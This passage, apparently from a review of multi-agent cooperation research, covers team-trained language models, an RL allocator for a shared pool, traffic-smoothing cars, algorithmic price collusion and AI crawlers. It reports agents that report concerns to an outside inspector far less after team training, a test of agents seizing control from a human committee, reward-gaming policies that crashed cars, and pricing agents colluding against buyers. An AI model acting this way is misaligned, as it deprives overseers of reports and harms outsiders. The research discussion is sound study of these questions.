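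The full method was not reliable either. In both Split No-Comm and Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs ended at about the greedy payoff. In the failed runs, the probabilities used to generate text drifted from those used in training, and the agents increasingly failed to follow the required answer format. When the researchers applied the Trust-and-Split settings to Olmo3 7B, a model from another family, all three runs broke down into malformed text. They had not adjusted the settings for Olmo3, so poor tuning may be the cause.

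The strength β also has to be set carefully, because agents become greedy if it is too low. If it is too high, they can raise their score by doing badly themselves, since a negative past result multiplied by a partner's loss gives a positive number.

### Moral rewards

A designer can also reward a model for following an explicit moral principle. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a utilitarian reward might be the sum of both payoffs. This is the same summed reward as before, so a partner can exploit the agent in the same way. A deontological reward depends on the action itself. For example, it might penalise the agent for defecting against a partner who has just cooperated, but not for defecting against one who has just defected.

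*Pedagogical Games* fine-tuned models with moral rewards on purely numerical games, without moral language, to test whether the effects carry over to other settings. Harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments fell by up to 35 per cent, but only after training on repeated public goods games, not on pairwise games of reciprocity, and only if the games were about as complex as the model could handle. Pairwise games may therefore be a poor setting for teaching cooperation in general, even if they teach tit-for-tat well.

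*MoralReason* (2025) instead trained models on written moral dilemmas. On kinds of dilemma not used in training, the score for utilitarian reasoning rose from 0.21 to 0.96 with a utilitarian reward, and the score for deontological reasoning rose from the same level to 0.66 with a deontological reward. Training for virtue ethics worked less well. These scores measure which theory a model's answers favour, and are only weak evidence of whether it would take fewer fish from a shared stock.

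### Training in larger groups

Some developers already train language models in teams. *Everyone Contributes!*, by Liang, Qu and colleagues, treats joint problem-solving as a public goods game in which models contribute in sequence. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in organisations of up to nine agents, made up of a chief executive and the specialists it hires. The agents shared one reward for tasks such as building software. The proportion of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague rose from 10 per cent to nearly 60 per cent.

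The researchers then tested the model, at ten points in training, on games it had not trained on. In a public goods game, agents contributed about half of their money early in training, 81 per cent at step 100, 31 per cent at step 150 and about half at the end. When they could punish one another, they contributed at least 94 per cent throughout.

In a Stag Hunt where six of eight players had to cooperate, the share that cooperated fell from 98 to 56 per cent. The agents' written reasoning referred more often to the safety of the guaranteed payoff, but no more often to self-interest. In Leibo and colleagues' terms, the agents showed more fear but not more greed. The team reward did not produce a general willingness to rely on others. The cause of the fall in cooperation is uncertain, because Zarov and colleagues did not train a comparable model on single-agent rewards.

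In the fishery test, agents asked for between 1.00 and 1.06 times the sustainable quota at every stage of training, and the stock never collapsed. But the instructions stated the quota, so the test shows only that training did not stop the model from keeping to a limit it was given. It does not show whether the model could find a limit itself or agree on one with other agents.

A shared reward also leaves out everyone outside the team. In a scenario where agents could take control from a human committee, none did so at any stage. Early in training, at least one agent in every run reported a concern to an independent inspector, but from step 100 onwards this happened in at most 7 per cent of runs. Zarov and colleagues suggest that reports fell because training never rewarded reporting to outsiders, though they did not test this explanation.

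### From two players to a lake

Piche and colleagues' games have no resource that can run out. Two greedy agents still earn 27.5 each in every round of Trust-and-Split, while five greedy fishers get 20 tons each once and then nothing. Models trained on the fishing game might learn restraint from the threat of collapse, or they might deplete the lake before they learn any. Restraint there can be an equilibrium for patient agents, but self-interested Q-learners did not reach it. It is an open question whether language models would reach it if each were trained on its own reward.

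*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* extends Advantage Alignment to larger groups by multiplying the agent's past advantages by the sum of all the other agents' advantages. After one fisher overfishes, the added term therefore has the same problem as tit-for-tat on the lake, because it pushes the agent to act against all four others rather than only the one responsible.

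Cooperative agents can still score well when they share resources with exploiters. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* also tested small networks in a seven-player orchard, where five copies of an aligned agent shared the apples with two exploiters. The copies scored 1.63, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a trained exploiter scores 1, and the best alternative scored 0.94. However, the researchers had picked the best of ten training runs.

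An experiment could use Advantage Alignment to train five language model agents on two versions of the lake. One version would show the agents every agent's catch, and the other would show them only the remaining stock. If the agents protect the fish only in the first version, the method depends on knowing whom to punish, which is information that many real fisheries lack.

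## Evidence from people and from systems in use

The communities in Ostrom's case studies made and enforced their own rules, which requires communication. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) asked whether an outside allocator could sustain a common pool among strangers who could not talk, vote or punish one another. Their allocator was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, with the players' total earnings as its reward.

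### A pool that people refill

Four players share a pool that starts at its maximum of 200 units. Each round, the allocator decides how many units each player gets. Players return some of their units and keep the rest as earnings. Every unit returned becomes 1.4 units in the pool, and the game ends early if the pool runs out.

Suppose the allocator splits all 200 units equally among the four players, so each gets 50. If each returns about 36 and keeps 14, the pool refills completely, and after 40 rounds each player has earned about 570. If all four keep everything in the first round, they earn 50 each and the game ends. But a player who returns one unit gets back only a quarter of 1.4, or 0.35 units, in the next round, so each player gains by leaving the refilling to the others.

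The allocator can change that incentive by taking past returns into account. Koster and colleagues compared it with simple rules that hand out the whole pool, R, each round:

player's share = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (player's last return / everyone's last returns)

At w = 1 all players get equal shares, and at w = 0 shares are proportional to what players returned in the previous round. Proportional sharing rewards players for refilling the pool, but a player who returns nothing in one round gets nothing in the next, so they have nothing to return and are shut out permanently.

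### Training on imitations of people

Reinforcement learning needs far more games than people can play. The researchers therefore recorded several hundred games under different values of w, trained neural networks to imitate the players, and trained the allocator on these virtual players. Then 160 new groups of four people played for money, 40 groups under each rule. Players did not know that the game would last 40 rounds, and their bonus depended on their earnings up to a randomly chosen round, so they had little reason to wait until the end to take more for themselves.

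| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that ended with all four players active | Inequality of earnings (Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (w = 1) | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed (w = 0.5) | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional (w = 0) | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Learned allocator | 65% | about 36% | just over 0.2 |

Inequality was low under the equal and mixed rules mainly because most pools collapsed before anyone had earned much. Proportional sharing kept many pools alive, but often with only one player left. Koster and colleagues report that players under the learned allocator earned about 150 per cent more in total than under proportional sharing, the best of the other three rules.

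### What the allocator learned

The allocator's offers depended on how full the pool was. When the pool was low, the allocator favoured players who had returned the most. As the pool filled, it shared more equally. The researchers confirmed this in games with virtual players by giving the allocator false information about the size of the pool, which changed its offers in the same way.

The allocator's punishments were also brief. A player who returned nothing typically received nothing for one to five rounds, then a fairly generous offer. Under proportional sharing, a single such choice shut the player out for good. The allocator's policy resembles forgiving versions of tit-for-tat, but it can withhold units from one player without hurting the other three, which a fisher on the lake cannot do.

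Like the Q-learners that emptied the lake, this allocator maximises its reward, but its reward includes everyone's earnings and it has none of its own. The players could remain selfish because the allocator controlled what each of them received. This is good evidence that a maximiser can serve a group when its objective is the group's, at least if it can also set quotas.

However, the objective was the sum of earnings, so it ignored how they were divided. In games that lasted to the end, higher totals went with lower inequality, but this was because of how people responded to the offers. A designer who cares about equality can't rely on maximising total earnings to produce it.

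### A rule that people can understand

Koster and colleagues then looked for a simpler rule that would behave like the network. They kept the formula for the player's share but let w depend on the pool:

w = (R/200)²²

When the pool is full, the rule gives every player the same amount. At 190 units, it splits about a third of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what each player returns. The equal part falls to a tenth at 180 units and almost nothing at 150. This steep drop matters because an excluded player needs enough units to rejoin the game. Such a player gets about 4 units when the pool is at 180, but would get less than a tenth of a unit at 150, and players cannot return anything from an offer below 1.

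In a second experiment with people, the simple rule and the learned allocator both produced higher earnings than proportional sharing, with no clear difference between the two. Earnings were more equal under the simple rule. The researchers then trained a new allocator on imitations of people who had played under these two rules. In a third experiment, with 80 groups for each rule, the new allocator produced higher total earnings than the simple rule but again divided them less equally.

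Players preferred the simple rule, rating it as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation. But the instructions explained how the simple rule worked, whereas players under the learned allocator read only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. The explanation may partly account for their preference. To separate its effect from that of the rule itself, researchers could describe the learned allocator's habits to some groups and withhold the description of the simple rule from others.

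The effect persisted as players gained experience. When groups played three games in a row, total earnings rose from the first game to the third under the new allocator and fell under proportional sharing. However, all the participants came from the United Kingdom and the United States, and the stakes were small, at £0.008 a point. Unlike fishers, the players also could not take from the pool themselves, so an allocator for a real fishery would need some way to enforce its quotas.

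### Allocation in a network

Many people depend on several local pools at once, such as a shared well and a shared pasture. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) extends the problem to networks in which each individual contributes to its own pool and its neighbours' pools. Individuals whose resources fall too low cannot contribute. The individuals are simulated and change strategy by a fixed formula based on payoffs, so this work adds no evidence about people.

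Equal allocation drove cooperation and resources to nearly zero. Proportional allocation kept about half of the population cooperating, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. In networks where a few individuals have very many neighbours, a learned planner raised cooperation to nearly 100 per cent, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3.

Oin and colleagues also derived simpler rules from the planner. In networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, a rule based on the level of resources was enough, as in the original game. In unequal networks, the rule also had to depend on position. It had to protect individuals with few neighbours from falling too low, reward those with a moderate number for contributing, and redistribute resources so that they did not pile up in the best-connected pools. A rule that works for four equal players may therefore fail in a fishery where some boats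 have access to many more grounds than others.

### A hundred cars on a motorway

Experiments like these can assign rules at random, but everyone in them has agreed to take part. Systems in use have real consequences, including for people who have not agreed to take part, such as the other drivers on a motorway in one field test.

When one driver on a crowded road brakes, the next often brakes harder, and the disturbance can grow into a wave in which cars stop and start for no visible reason. These waves waste fuel, but a car that slows down early and leaves a gap can absorb part of a wave, which helps everyone behind it. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how a consortium of universities and carmakers put 100 such cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville in November 2022. Hired drivers stayed at the wheel while software adjusted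 the cruise control. A central server suggested target speeds, and in most of the cars a policy trained with PPO chose the speed and following distance.

Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, describe how the reward for this policy changed during development. The first version penalised the car's own fuel use and hard acceleration. In simulation, cars crashed to avoid further penalties or left enormous gaps. A second version added a penalty for gaps that were too small or too large, but the crashes continued and most of the resulting policies increased fuel use. Some policies saved fuel for the car itself but did not benefit the traffic as a whole.

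The third version counted the fuel used by the car and the 24 human-driven cars behind it. The crashes stopped, and fuel economy improved by 20 per cent for the whole group and 27 per cent for the automated car. Later versions raised the group's gain to 23 per cent. The reward in the version used on the road was

r = 1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − v*)² − c₃F − c₄P

where a is the car's acceleration, v its speed, v* the speed suggested by the server, F the average fuel use of the group, and P is 1 if the gap is outside the allowed range and 0 otherwise. The constants c₁ to c₄ set the weights.

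When the objective changed from the car's own fuel use to the group's, the policy also began to plan further ahead and to use past speeds of the car in front, so the results do not isolate the effect of the wider objective. The first two versions mostly failed to save fuel for anyone, including the car itself, so poor learning was part of the problem. A fair comparison would train policies on both objectives with the same planning horizon and the same information.

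### What happened on the road

The researchers expected the test cars to make up only 1 to 3 per cent of the traffic, according to *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023), which covers a hand-designed controller in the same test. In a simulation by Jang and colleagues, fuel economy improved by 9.1 per cent when 4 per cent of the cars were automated. On the real road, 276 cameras along about four miles recorded the position of every vehicle, and the researchers estimated fuel use from each vehicle's movements.

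The waves persisted. Lee and colleagues had not expected so few cars to remove them, but they offer two kinds of evidence that the cars helped. The first compares two mornings. On 16 November the automated control was on for 38 per cent of the time, and a large patch of high fuel use appeared where all the test cars had it switched off. On 17 November it was on for 78 per cent of the time, and no patch of that size appeared. The second is how a single wave changed on the first morning. It weakened as two cars with the control on passed through it, grew as four cars with the control off passed through, and weakened again when more cars with the control on arrived.

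These observations fit the idea that the cars smoothed traffic, but they don't establish it. Traffic varies from morning to morning, and the control was on more often on the second day because drivers had become more comfortable with it and the data connection was more reliable. Drivers may also have switched it off because traffic was already bad. Switching the control on and off at random times, on many days, would deal with both problems.

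Some of the missing baseline data is now available. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses nine weeks of weekday morning traffic, recorded on the same stretch of road in 2024, to estimate how far smoothing could cut emissions. It does not report a second test of the cars.

The field test also leaves out the choice that creates a social dilemma, because the drivers were paid to use the system. A car owner who leaves a gap has to put up with any annoyance when others cut in, while much of the fuel saving goes to strangers. Lee and colleagues note that commercial cruise control is designed mostly for safety and the driver's comfort, so carmakers may need a reason to install anything else.

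### Sellers that cooperate against buyers

Cooperation can also harm outsiders. Two shops earn more if both charge high prices than if both charge low ones, but each can gain customers by undercutting the other. This is a social dilemma for the shops, and if they cooperate, buyers pay more.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simulated firms set prices by Q-learning. Each firm maximised its own discounted profit and could see the previous period's prices, but could not communicate. With two firms, average profits typically ended up 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The firms learned to punish price cuts temporarily. When the researchers forced one firm to cut its price, the other cut its own price too, and both returned to high prices over the next few periods.

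Ordinary Q-learners can therefore learn reciprocity, although they failed to on the lake. They probably succeeded here because each firm could see what its single rival had done, and because a price war did not destroy the market the way overfishing destroys a fish stock. With four firms, profits remained above the competitive level, but by less. Learning also took hundreds of thousands of periods, which is too slow for a shop that changes its prices a few times a day, unless it first trains its software in simulation. Language models may not need such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that models told to seek profit reached high prices quickly, and that small changes in the wording of the prompt affected how high those prices were.

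Evidence from real markets is less direct. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They could observe prices but not which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as faster reactions to rivals. Margins rose by about 9 per cent on average at stations that adopted the software, but adopters without local competitors saw no increase. Where two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28 per cent if both did.

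Better demand forecasting does not easily explain this pattern, because it should also help a station with no competitors. The increase took about a year to appear, which would fit software that gradually learned not to undercut. But nobody outside the companies knew what the software maximised or whether it used reinforcement learning, and a fixed rule that always matches a rival's price cut could also discourage undercutting. Stations that adopt software may also differ from others in ways that affect margins. The researchers could not assign the software at random, so they used adoption decisions by each brand's headquarters to reduce this problem.

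Software can also raise prices without learning to reciprocate, if competitors all give their data to one supplier. RealPage's software, for example, recommends rents to landlords. In November 2025 the US Justice Department proposed a settlement that would restrict the company's use of competing landlords' private data. A regulator can check for this kind of data sharing, but has no agreement to find when separate programs have each learned to keep prices high.

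### Crawlers and small websites

AI companies and others use crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically, to collect text for training models and answering questions. A website's capacity is a common-pool resource, because one visitor's downloads can slow the site for others. The website's operator pays for the capacity, while the crawler's owner gets the data.

Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for software projects, reported in *AI crawlers need to be more respectful* (2024) that one crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in a month, which cost the site more than $5,000. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (2025) that the bandwidth used to download images and other media had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024. Bots accounted for about 35 per cent of page views but 65 per cent of the most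 expensive traffic. People mostly read popular pages, which Wikimedia keeps on servers near them, whereas crawlers also request obscure pages that must come from its main data centres.

In *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face* (2025), Drew DeVault, founder of the code-hosting site SourceHut, described dozens of brief outages a week. Dealing with crawlers took between 20 and 100 per cent of DeVault's working time each week.

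The operators can measure traffic and costs directly, but they often have to infer who is responsible. DeVault reports that crawlers used tens of thousands of internet addresses and posed as ordinary browsers. The owners' aims are even harder to establish. Read the Docs attributed its 73 terabytes to a bug that made the crawler download the same files repeatedly, which helped nobody. None of these reports shows that a crawler learned its behaviour from a reward. They are evidence of what happens when the people who run a program don't bear the damage it does, and a simple script can cause such damage as easily as a learning agent.

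The web already has a norm for this situation, a file called robots.txt in which a site can list the pages crawlers should leave alone. Nothing forces a crawler to obey it, and DeVault reports that many don't. One careful crawler does little harm, but a small site may fail if every company feels free to copy all of it. Psychologists used a similar story about a fishing hook to study universalisation.

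Some website operators therefore use computational puzzles instead of relying on crawlers to respect robots.txt. Anubis, a free program released in 2025, makes each visitor's browser solve a small puzzle before it shows the page. One reader barely notices the extra work, but it adds up for a crawler that requests millions of pages. Everyone has to do this work, including readers with old phones and archivists who would have respected robots.txt, and a company that values the data enough can pay for the computing power.
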